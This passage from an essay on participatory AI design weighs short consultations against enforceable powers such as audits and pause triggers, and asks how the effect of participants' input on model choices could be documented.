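Some of the practitioners Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended modest efforts. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing. The same person pointed out that participants "have a life to live" and can't be present for every decision. Delgado and colleagues reply that some forms of participation are worse than none. They can take up people's time for somebody else's benefit, strengthen whoever is already powerful in the community, or replace a more serious process.

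Both sides have a point, depending on what the participation is for. Two hours is long enough for a patroller to mention how few flagged edits volunteers have time to read, so even a short consultation can easily improve a decision. It does much less for people's right to a say, because the organisation remains free to ignore them. It may even leave them worse off if the organisation later presents the meeting as their consent.

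Organisers can avoid much of this harm by stating beforehand which decisions are open and who will make them. Delgado and colleagues recommend this, and they don't insist that every project give people full control. But a project that openly leaves the decision to managers is still only consulting people. *The urban right to AI* (2026) criticises projects that stop at surveys and one-off consultations, and favours enforceable powers such as audit rights and triggers that pause a system. For example, an encyclopedia could promise to switch off its bot if the bot undid a larger share of newcomers' good edits than the model card states.

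In Cooper and Zafiroglu's interviews, one person gave a blunter defence, saying that "innovation is not a consensus-building process". Another questioned whether people who only use a product need to help make it. That is a fair question about a music app, which unhappy users can delete, but a poor argument for excluding defendants or hospital patients, who usually can't choose which model is used to assess them.

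### Input that changes nothing

A project can appear in these counts even if participation had no effect on the model. Suppose three organisations ask editors about a threshold. The first lowers it at the editors' request, the second gets their approval for the threshold its developers had already chosen, and the third ignores their objections. All three would count towards the 10%, although only one changed its model. Because the counts measure how often organisations take input, not what the input changes, a low count doesn't show that deliberation fails when people try it.

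The interviews address the effect of participation more directly, but they give only the organisers' side. Delgado and colleagues, and Cooper and Zafiroglu, acknowledge that they did not speak to the participants. Participants might disagree with the organisers about how open the decision was, or might have been content to leave the choice of model to the engineers.

One researcher interviewed by Delgado and colleagues described people changing their minds during a project that asked them to compare pairs of options for allocating a resource. By the end, many had very different priorities from those they began with. Someone might start by wanting resources nearby, then wonder whether poverty should count too. The researcher compared modelling such values to "trying to hit a moving target". The changes came while people were making comparisons, so this is not evidence that discussion caused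 them.

Mushkani proposes that every project document who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced, and how their input became a decision. For the choice of a model, a reviewer would also need to know which candidates were on offer, which one was running a year later, and which one the developers would have used otherwise. To provide a record of this last point, developers could write down their preferred model before the first meeting. Sloane and colleagues suggest a shared database of participation failures, which would include cases that researchers have little reason to publish.
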